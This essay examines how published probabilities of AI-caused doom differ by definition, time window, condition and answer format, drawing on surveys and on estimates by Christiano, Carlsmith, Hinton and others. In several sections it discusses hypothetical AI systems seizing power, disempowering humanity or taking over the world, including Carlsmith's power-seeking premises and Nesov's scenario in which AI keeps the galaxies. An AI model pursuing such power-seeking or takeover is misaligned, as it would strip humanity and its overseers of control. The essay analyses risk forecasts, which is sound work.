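They could show where they differ by comparing gambles, which is how Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value. On their definition, the best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. Gustav would give up a guaranteed comfortable future only for a gamble with more than a 90% chance of the best one. Frida would accept a gamble that almost certainly ended in extinction. (She may find this hard to believe of herself, and that would be a reason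 to reconsider her theory of value.)

Extinction can't be the standard for everyone. Greaves notes that it's less clear how bad an early extinction would be on "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that how well things go for people matters, not how many people there are. Someone with such a view could fear extinction for the sake of everyone now alive but deny that it would destroy an astronomical amount of value.

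### What happened when researchers were asked about value

Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent his two-question survey in May 2021 to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied.

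Two survey questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked about this happening because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research, and the second about it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. One person answered about 2% to both, and another answered 98% and 96%.

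For the first question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare the future with that of an otherwise similar world that made a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working on safety for 200 years before anyone built AGI. They were not to compare it with a future in which God hands humanity a perfect program. He gave no such baseline for the second question, and one respondent, who answered 80%, asked which worlds to compare.

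Others objected to the wording. One respondent, who gave 20% to both questions, found "drastically less" confusing because it could describe either a great future that might have been far greater or a world that AI had destroyed. This person tried to "split the difference", so the 20% isn't an estimate for either reading. Another gave 50% to the second question but said that the most plausible narrow reading would make it more like 15%. Taken literally, the question also seemed to cover futures that fall short because nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. This respondent's two estimates differ by about 35 points, which is more than the median answer to either question.

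After Bensinger published the results, a reader asked whether losing 0.1% of an astronomically valuable future would count, since that is an enormous loss in absolute terms. The reader suggested naming a percentage or asking for the expected share of value lost. Bensinger replied that he had meant a large relative loss and would probably name a number if he ran the survey again. He said he had left the threshold vague because many AI catastrophes would be so extreme that it wouldn't matter. If a failure almost always destroys at least 98% of the future's value, a threshold of 50% gives the same answer as one of 80%. This argument again assumes Dichotomy, so it works only for respondents who share that picture of the future, and the person who split the difference apparently didn't.

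The answers also depended heavily on who replied. On the second question, the mean was 80% among MIRI staff and about 28% among people who named another employer. A separate survey of 75 researchers, from an overlapping set of organisations, asked about an "existential catastrophe due to AI" and found a mean of 23% and a median of 10%. It also counted misuse, so its figures should have been higher than Bensinger's. One of its organisers suspected that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, even though both phrases were meant to describe the same thing. But only one of the 43 people who named an employer in that survey worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's, and the answer formats differed, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

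### Is a comfortable life under AI control doom?

David Denkenberger, who studies global catastrophes, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to pick the mildest scenario they would still call doom. He offered 11, starting with a catastrophe of suffering and human extinction. In milder ones, AI keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station, kills a tenth of humanity while taking control, or takes control without bloodshed and rapidly makes people better off. In the mildest, everyone gains but inequality grows. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The respondents were few and chose to take part, but they belong to a community in which Bostrom's definition is well known.

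Denkenberger also asked participants for probabilities if AGI arrives. The median was 15% for mass death, though only 12 people answered that question, and 15% for disempowerment without mass death. Most participants did not count disempowerment as doom, so he put the group's median P(doom) at 15%. One participant gave 15% to mass death and 60% to disempowerment without it, so this person's P(doom) is 15% if doom means only mass death and 75% if it also includes disempowerment.

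Ordering the scenarios involves a judgement about value. On Denkenberger's scale, a permanent but bloodless takeover is milder than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and leaves people in charge. Frida would reverse that order because people can recover from the catastrophe. Denkenberger expected some people to disagree with his ordering and asked them to explain their choices.

Vladimir Nesov, a writer on LessWrong, argued that this ambiguity lets people sound more optimistic than they are. Many people wouldn't call it doom if AI systems left humans the Solar System and kept the roughly 4 billion reachable galaxies. Someone can therefore defend a low P(doom) in public while expecting humanity to lose almost everything it could have had. The ambiguity can also help pessimists, who may state a very high P(doom) that includes mild disempowerment, even though they put extinction at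 only 50%. Nesov proposed dropping the word "doom" and asking people how likely they think permanent disempowerment is.

Some readers thought it absurd to put the loss of galaxies that nobody owns in the same category as the violent death of everyone alive. They said most people judge the future by comparing it with the present. Nesov answered that humanity is the only known intelligent species in a position to settle those galaxies, and that humanity has no reason to give them up until AGI exists. But a civilization without AGI might also never settle other galaxies, perhaps because doing so would take too many resources. As one reader said, it would be strange to call such people doomed if they were flourishing.

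Another reply was that the comfortable scenario is too unlikely to matter much, since AI systems powerful enough to take the universe would have to respect humanity's boundaries while doing so. Nesov thinks it could easily happen, because AI systems would give up almost nothing by sparing the Solar System but a great deal by sharing the galaxies. He also argues that the definition of "doom" shouldn't depend on a forecast. If people leave disempowerment out because they consider it improbable, they will misunderstand anyone who considers it likely.

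A third objection is that "humans keep the Solar System" is an incomplete description of an outcome, because it leaves out what the AI systems do with the rest of the universe. Systems that chose to leave humans the Solar System might have decent enough values to do something good elsewhere. One reader guessed that most people who call this future acceptable would change their minds if the AI systems turned everything else into paperclips. Two people may therefore judge it differently because they assume different things about the rest of the universe.

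Nesov's proposal would remove much of the confusion about who is in control, but it wouldn't settle how bad losing control would be. People who want to compare expected losses would still have to say how bad they think it would be.

### Losing most of the value without a catastrophe

The share of value lost can be very large even if AI never takes over and nobody dies. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, divides humanity's prospects into two factors. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century, and "Flourishing" is the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, as a percentage of the best feasible future. He puts Surviving above 80% and Flourishing below 10%.

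If the chance of survival is exactly 80% and surviving futures are worth exactly 10% of the best feasible future on average, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible one (0.8 × 0.1). The expected loss is therefore 92%, although the probability of catastrophe is only 20%. Eliminating that risk would gain 2 percentage points (0.2 × 0.1), because the rescued futures would also be worth 10% on average. Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72 points (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much.

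These calculations depend on the 10%, and Moorhouse and MacAskill give several reasons it could be so low. People in a rich and peaceful world might treat conscious digital minds as property, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. They might settle space in a way that wastes most of its resources. One such mistake could remove most of the future's value if that value is the product of several factors. For example, a future that scores 100% on four factors and 10% on a fifth has an average score of 82% but only 10% of the possible value. The estimate is also measured against a demanding baseline, a "best feasible" future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

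Many people will object that a future can be wonderful without being anywhere near that standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people at any time live in freedom and peace, with nature restored and very little suffering. If this future has only 10% of the value of the best feasible one, then by their definition a gamble with an 89% chance of extinction and an 11% chance of the best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Few people would take that gamble on humanity's behalf. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but think that most plausible moral views lead to it.

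The natural way to avoid having to prefer the gamble is to say, like Gustav, that value has an upper limit and that the utopia comes close to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises two difficulties for this view. If value has a limit for the universe as a whole, then how much good people can do today depends on how many happy beings lived in ancient societies or on distant planets, which seems irrelevant. It's also hard to believe in a similar limit on how bad things can get, since ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. These are serious problems for a theory of value, but having to prefer the gamble is a serious problem too.

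MacAskill considers a different objection the strongest, that improving the long-run future may be much harder than preventing a catastrophe. That matters for deciding what to work on, but of the two, only the objection about utopia affects the expected loss. If surviving futures are worth 90% of the best one instead of 10%, the expected loss falls from 92% to 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9), while the probability of catastrophe is still 20%.

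## Can the figures given by individual researchers be compared?

Most people who state a P(doom) don't say which outcome, date, causes and human response they have in mind. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given separate figures for several outcomes. Because all of these figures come from one person, the gaps between them reflect differences in the outcomes being estimated.

### One researcher, many answers

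In a podcast interview in April 2023, Christiano put the chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level at about "50-50". He put the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die at 10% to 20%. Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) reported both figures, but one version of its headline turned the lower one into a chance of AI "conquering humanity", without the deaths. After seeing people misinterpret his numbers, Christiano wrote a post that answered several versions of the question:

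| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

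(Powerful AI here means AI that makes human labour obsolete.)

The 46% is more than twice each of the other totals and about four times the 11% for deaths in a takeover. The two podcast figures fit this breakdown, with "50-50" close to the 46% and "10 to 20%" close to the 11%.

None of these numbers is a probability of extinction. Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so the 20% is only an upper limit on his estimate of extinction in those ten years. He also acknowledged that adding the 9% to the third total was imprecise, because he had treated the death of most people as nearly the same as extinction. If humanity could recover from a third of those disasters, the total would be 43%.

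Christiano's figures already account for the efforts he expects people to make. One reader put the risk at 95% or more if efforts to govern AI are absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano replied that with no effort to avoid a takeover, he would put its probability at about 50%, though he thought "no effort" was hard to define. He took the gap between 50% and 95% as a real disagreement. The reader then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever people try turns out to be insufficient. That condition differs from making no effort and makes a high figure almost automatic, so the two, though careful, had briefly compared answers to different questions.

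Christiano warned that his numbers had only "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. A gap of that size between two people's estimates may therefore not reflect a real disagreement. But even as both numbers shift, his estimate for irreversible damage has to be at least as high as his estimate for takeover, because irreversible damage includes every takeover.

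### Three years later

In September 2026, as Chivers reported, Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI soon, but he gave no number. He gave a rough idea of what "meaningful" meant in November, when Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him about the risk of a takeover within 6 to 12 months. He said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" over the next year. This is still a loose figure, because anything above about 3% is proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%.

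He was more specific about the outcome in a series of lectures that month. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals run the world as humans do today, and nobody can stop them. The definition doesn't require any deaths, though Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. He called the risk of a takeover within three years "high". He would expect "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

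That is almost the same as the 50% he gave in 2023 for a world that made no effort to avoid a takeover. The two conditions aren't identical, but they are close enough to suggest that he hasn't become much more pessimistic about a careless world. His view of how soon the danger will arrive has clearly changed. He may also have less faith in the response, since he now calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies, but he gave no number to compare with the earlier 22%.

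It is easy to leave out the condition on the 50% estimate. In his introduction, Wiblin first says that the risk may be as high as 50% without significant additional precautions, but later refers only to driving it "down from 50%". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), keeps the 50% and the condition but changes the outcome to "things end disastrously".

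Christiano said in the lectures that the most likely cause of death for most people in the room is an AI accident, which implies a minimum probability. If cancer would otherwise cause a quarter of the deaths in that audience, AI would have to cause more than 20% of them to rank first, since cancer would cause a quarter of the remaining 80%. This is a lifetime risk to the people listening, so it doesn't replace any of the figures in his 2023 table, but it is hard to reconcile with an 11% chance that most humans die in a takeover unless he has become more worried.

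### A single, narrow event

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one figure for one carefully described event. For it to happen, six claims have to be true by 2070:

1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use them.
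3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, for instance more than $1 trillion worth.
5. This grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six claims coming true at about 5% in April 2021. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers can expect to live to see whether the claims come true.

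Carlsmith's estimate doesn't cover people who use obedient AI to destroy or dominate others, AI systems that do harm without seeking power, or anything after 2070. He says there are other reasons to worry about AI, including other existential catastrophes, so his overall P(doom) could be well above 10% without contradicting this estimate.

The sixth claim is a judgement about value rather than a forecast, so someone who thinks a world run by AI systems might be fine can accept the first five claims and reject it. Christiano's definition of takeover doesn't require a bad result, so his estimate is best compared with Carlsmith's probability for the first five claims together. By the containment rule, that probability can't be lower than Carlsmith's probability for all six. The two estimates also cover different periods, since Christiano's 22% has no end date and Carlsmith's figure stops at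 2070. With those allowances, they measure fairly similar things.

### Breakdowns that change the order

Other people also divide their estimates by outcome, but they differ in which part they call "doom". A critical reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, titled *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, gives a P(doom) of 2.6%, which covers only misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. It gives about 8% to AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, such as people using it for that purpose. If the two don't overlap, they add up to about 10.6%, roughly four times the stated P(doom).

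A commenter on Christiano's post started from two tasks, aligning AI and taking over the world. They gave a 40% chance that AI takes over before anyone solves alignment, added a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misuse, and set aside a third of their total probability for futures that fit none of their categories. This left roughly 24% for takeover, 31% for doom, 36% for a good outcome and 33% for "???". An interviewer who heard only the 31% would probably assume the commenter considered the other 69% safe. The commenter thought their figures resembled Christiano's mainly because such numbers carry little information.

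Breaking down two people's estimates by outcome can even reverse which of them seems more worried. According to a listener's summary of an interview, Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, put his P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Christiano's 46% is nearly four times Buterin's 12%. But Christiano gives a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, and extinction in that period can be no more likely than that. If he thinks fewer than 45% of those disasters would kill everyone, his probability of extinction is below 9%. Buterin would then be more worried about extinction, though the two deadlines differ somewhat.

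### The statements of September and October 2026

Few of the public statements of autumn 2026 came with a breakdown, and some changed within hours as journalists repeated them. The first came on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave a figure the next day. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He almost certainly meant the chance that AI will kill everyone, though read literally, the figure might be the chance that it becomes *able* to. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* quotes a follow-up in which he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about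 superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He therefore specified an outcome, a deadline and how it might happen, but not what he expected governments to do.

Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon in the headline. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be only about 3% or 4% by 2030. Hindustan Times made the opposite mistake and gave Coxon's warning Hubinger's deadline, "within the next decade". Maxwell (2026), in the summary of *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned Hubinger's figure into a business-as-usual estimate by adding a condition that Hubinger had not attached, "without proper safeguards".

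Geoffrey Hinton didn't volunteer his number that week. The BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked if he, too, thought AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. He said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. The ten years came from the question, but Hinton's other remarks support that reading. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听*, reports that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in ten or less. (It also attributes Hubinger's estimate to Coxon.)

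A month later, Hinton put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% over the coming decades, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, which reports on his interview with the Guardian. The article's summary presents this as an increase from the 10% he gave in 2023. It may not be one, because a longer period allows for a higher probability, and in September he had accepted 10% for the next ten years alone.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI systems, published a series of video interviews with researchers including Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes Irving, in Italian translation, comparing the probability of human extinction to a coin flip. The quoted sentence gives no date or cause, though the interviews were about AI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies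 rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Nanda put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". He didn't give a date either. The interviews don't show how common such views are inside the companies, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and, as SMARTmania notes, acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

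Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, gave the highest figure. Aaj Tak's *3 साल में खत्म हो सकती है इंसानी दुनिया?* reports that, when asked for a percentage, he put the risk of humanity ending within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or slowdown. He added that regulation and a slowdown were both still quite possible. The Hindi article includes the condition and explains why it matters, but its headline gives only the 70%.

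In the table, a dash means that the speaker didn't say.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Window | Condition | Route | Assumed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Above 10% | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | – | AI systems seek power and disempower humanity | Includes attempts at correction |
| Hubinger, September | Above 10% | All humans dead | Ten years | – | Superintelligence from self-improvement | – |
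| Hinton, September | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | All humans dead | Ten years, from the question | – | Many, including viruses and cyberattacks | – |
| Hinton, October | 10–20% | Extinction | Coming decades | – | – | – |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | – | – | – | – |
| Nanda | At least 10% | Extinction | – | – | – | – |
| Williams | 70% | End of humanity | Three years | No regulation or slowdown | – | Neither of these |
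| Christiano, November | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year | – | AI systems pursue their own goals | Precautions he expects |
| Christiano, November | About 50% | AI takeover | – | Fastest and easiest development | AI systems pursue their own goals | Nobody slows down for safety |

### Which pairs are comparable?

Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's September answer match best, because Derbyshire was asking Hinton about Hubinger's claim, so both concern the death of every human within ten years. But Hinton was judging whether someone else's number was reasonable, and he might also have called 5% or 20% reasonable. His answer is therefore weak evidence that two people arrived at 10% independently.

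Irving's and Nanda's figures can also be compared, if both meant extinction caused by AI at any date. Nanda's "at least 10%" is a lower limit that someone who believes 50% could truthfully give, so the two estimates may be closer than they look. Irving is probably more worried, since people who believe 50% don't usually say "at least 10%", but it's impossible to tell how much more from what they said.

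Irving and Christiano both spoke of a coin flip, but their figures are much less comparable. Irving was giving the chance of extinction and stated no condition, while Christiano was giving the chance of AI takeover if the world builds AI as fast as it can. In 2023 Christiano thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people. If he still thinks so, his coin flip implies roughly a 25% chance that most people die in that world, and a lower chance of extinction.

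Comparing Williams with Hubinger requires weighting Williams's 70% by the chance that the world gets neither regulation nor a slowdown. Even if either response removed the danger completely, his overall estimate would be as low as 10% only if he thought a response was at least 86% likely (1 − 10/70), which is more than "quite possible" suggests. If he considers a response 50% likely and thinks it would leave a 5% risk, his overall figure is 37.5% (0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 5%). Williams is therefore probably more worried than someone who gives 10% for a decade, though not by the factor of seven that the published numbers suggest. The size of the gap remains unclear, partly because Hubinger said *more* than 10%.

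Several other figures in the table are close to 10%, but they refer to a takeover within a year, the death of everyone within ten years, a catastrophe by 2070 and extinction at any time. Their similarity doesn't show that the researchers agree. Someone who gave a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year would presumably give a higher figure for a catastrophe by 2070, and someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction at any time might give 1% for the next decade.

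### Lists of P(doom) values

Popular lists put figures like these in one column. Wikipedia's article on P(doom) has a table of individual estimates, and PauseAI's list includes a warning that definitions differ and notes on some entries. News sites leave out most of these notes. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*, from 2024, places researchers on a single "p(doom) scale", from Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, through Hinton at 10% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%, to Roman Yampolskiy at 99.999999%. Of these figures, only Hinton's has a time limit, which is 20 years.

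Christiano could go almost anywhere in the middle of that scale, depending on which of his estimates the compiler uses. His 11% estimate would put him next to Hinton, and his 46% estimate would put him well above Bengio. Someone reading the list can't see that the compiler had to choose an estimate.

Ranking by percentage also hides changes in timing. Hinton would be at 10% both in TechRadar's 2024 article and in September 2026, but the first figure covers 20 years and the second covers ten. The average annual risk he accepts as reasonable has therefore doubled, from about 0.5% to about 1%.

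Some entries also repeat others. Elon Musk's figure comes from a 2024 event where, according to TechRadar, he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was "about 10% or 20% or something like that". A list that includes both men therefore contains Hinton's estimate twice.

Reports can also drop the conditions attached to an estimate. Windows Central's *Will AI end humanity?*, also from 2024, embeds a list from a Reddit forum and gives 99.9% for Yampolskiy. The text explains that he expects the end of humanity unless people manage to write complex software without any bugs over the next century, but the headline gives only the percentage. International Business Times goes further and calls the estimates by Hinton, Hubinger, Amodei and Yudkowsky "different numbers on the same claim", that the default trajectory isn't safe. All four would accept that claim, but their numbers don't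 measure how strongly each of them believes it. Yudkowsky's near-certainty assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods, and Amodei's range is for a catastrophe on the scale of civilization.

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Even gut feelings can be compared if they are about the same event, but a bigger problem is that some speakers may not be trying to forecast at all. DoNews reports that when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number had no scientific basis, Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Either 10% or 20% would make that point, but the difference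 could move him past several other people on a ranked list.

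## How much does the answer format change a small probability?

Nearly every P(doom) that researchers have stated publicly is a round number, such as 10%, 20% or 50%. Rounding matters little in the middle of the scale, where someone who believes 47% may say 50%, but it can distort an answer greatly near zero. If someone thinks the chance of extinction is 0.01%, rounding to 1% makes their answer 100 times too high, and rounding to 0% implies that extinction is impossible.

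### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

For probabilities below 1%, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies such as 1 in 10,000, because they avoid decimals. But people misread frequencies too. Someone comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may conclude that the second event is more likely because 700 is the larger number.

Some people also say 50% when they mean they have no idea, a habit that the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described in 1999. If ten of 100 respondents do this when they would have said 1% after some thought, they raise the group's mean by 4.9 percentage points. AI researchers' mean of 16.2% in 2023 may include answers like these, which look the same as answers from researchers who do think the probability of extinction is 50%.

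Caution can have a similar effect. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, gives the example of Ed, who has to estimate the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure of anything, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer 700 times too high. He wrongly assumes that an event he knows little about can't be very unlikely.

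Guesses at small probabilities can also be off by a larger factor than most guesses. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it's between ten thousand and a billion, so even a terrible guess is within a factor of 100,000. A probability has no such lower limit. titotal shows a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

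### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute tested answer formats alongside the XPT. It asked 912 college graduates to estimate, as percentages, the same probabilities that the tournament's participants estimated. The graduates' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The Institute then went back to people from the same sample with a different question. It showed them the probabilities of about ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". These are the medians:

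| Outcome by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The two formats differ by almost six orders of magnitude, meaning that one has to divide the first answer by ten almost six times to reach the second. No change of outcome, deadline or condition has moved a group's median nearly as far. (titotal compares the 5% with the 1 in 30 million, but the second figure is for AI alone.)

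The median for AI hardly changed relative to the median for all causes, though. It was 40% as large in the first format and 50% as large in the second. Perhaps people have a fairly stable sense of which danger is greater but not of how great either is. A ratio of medians is only weak evidence for this, since it may not match any individual's answers.

Unlike the first question, the second asked for odds and listed rare events. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed testing these changes separately. One group would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. Another would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If only the first group's answers fell sharply, the rare events would be the cause, and if only the second group's did, the odds format would be.

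### Which answer is closer to what people believe?

People asked to type a percentage into an empty box tend to give a whole number, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. A median of 2% is so close to that limit that many respondents may have meant only "unlikely". Karger, the Institute's research director, gives an example in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). As he recalls, when an interviewer asked Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist and then put it at about 15%.

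But listing rare events may make people's answers too low. In a further survey, the Institute removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number shown. They may have believed that number, or they may have meant "as unlikely as possible". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wasn't sure what to conclude from these answers.

One way to test such an answer is to compare it with a familiar risk. An estimate of 1 in 30 million implies that AI is 100 times less likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 than lightning is to kill a given person, while an estimate of 2% implies that it is 6,000 times more likely. Many respondents would probably hesitate to accept either claim, and the comparison they would accept without hesitation would be better evidence of their belief than a number typed without a comparison.

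Examples can also give people information they lack. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that lightning kills about one person in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, which is closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. In this single case, the example raised the answer instead of lowering it.

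It's unclear how much of this applies to specialists. By September 2024 the Institute hadn't repeated the test with superforecasters or experts. One of its employees, commenting on the tournament's results, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could be enormous, for example if answering in odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000. The superforecasters' median XPT estimate for AI extinction by 2100 would then fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000, which would make the superforecasters slightly more worried than the experts.

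Answer format also affects AI researchers' forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that asking for years instead of probabilities changed every forecast, but in the later surveys that effect was roughly a factor of two rather than 600,000.

Researchers can test which answer formats give more accurate estimates on events whose probabilities they know, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, but not on extinction. Karger said that in an early trial of this kind, with a few hundred people, some formats had proved more accurate than others. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) describes another approach, in which people say whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning instead of giving a number. A deeper problem, also listed in that plan, is that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but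 exaggerate it when prompted to think about it. If so, asking people about extinction raises their estimates of it.

### Listing causes and multiplying steps

A question can also change an answer by the amount of detail it gives. In 1994, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, on which people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence a person can think of for it. If A and B are the only two possibilities,

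judged probability of A = *s*(A) ÷ [*s*(A) + *s*(B)].

People usually assign a higher total probability to an event when they judge its parts separately, because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. Tversky and Koehler found that students attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes, but when the students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Similarly, someone who gives a 5% chance that AI causes extinction might give 2% each to AI causing it through loss of control, an engineered virus, a war and any other means, for a total of 8%.

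Listing the alternatives has the reverse effect, because it increases their support. That may help to explain why the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a mean of 9% on the question with five boxes but 16.2% on the general question. Suppose the support is 16.2 for extinction and 83.8 for everything else. For the extra boxes alone to reduce the answer to 9%, the support for everything else would have to almost double, to about 164. That seems too large an effect for a list of four alternatives, so something else probably contributed.

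Carlsmith worried about an effect in the opposite direction. He gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and then multiplied. Anyone who is a little too cautious about every premise will end up with a product that is far too low. Here are his 2021 figures, next to invented ones that are ten points higher for each of the first five premises:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Less cautious |
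|---|---|---|
| Capable planning systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 75% |
| This permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 50% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **12%** |

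Two people who differ by at most ten points on each premise could therefore differ by more than a factor of two in the result. This gap can grow with the number of premises.

titotal recalls a forecast that may have gone wrong like this. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He reasoned that Trump had to survive six stages and had a 50% chance at each, which gives 1.6%. Trump won. A 2% event can of course happen, but Silver later accepted that his estimate had been too low. The likeliest mistake was to treat the stages as unrelated, when a candidate who survives the early ones has shown that he can survive the others. With a 50% chance at the first stage and 80% at each of the remaining five, the answer is 16%.

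Splitting an event into steps is still reasonable, because an event that requires six things to go a certain way is less likely than any one of the six, and ignoring the steps leads to overestimates. Forecasters can check their estimates by calculating the risk both ways, once by adding up separate causes and once by multiplying steps. If someone gets 15% from the causes and 5% from the steps, one of the lists contains a judgement they don't really hold. A reader of Morris's plan suggested a similar check, in which the survey shows respondents what their answers imply and lets them revise those answers.

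### Ranges instead of an empty box

Some surveys, including the one at Soares's Harvard talk, offer ranges to choose from. This avoids meaningless precision, but respondents can't express a small probability if the ranges are equal. Suppose a survey offers five ranges, the lowest being 0–20%. People who believe 0.001%, 1% and 15% all tick the same box. An analyst who calculates the mean from midpoints will count each of them as 10%, so the published mean would be 10% even if every respondent believed 0.001%.

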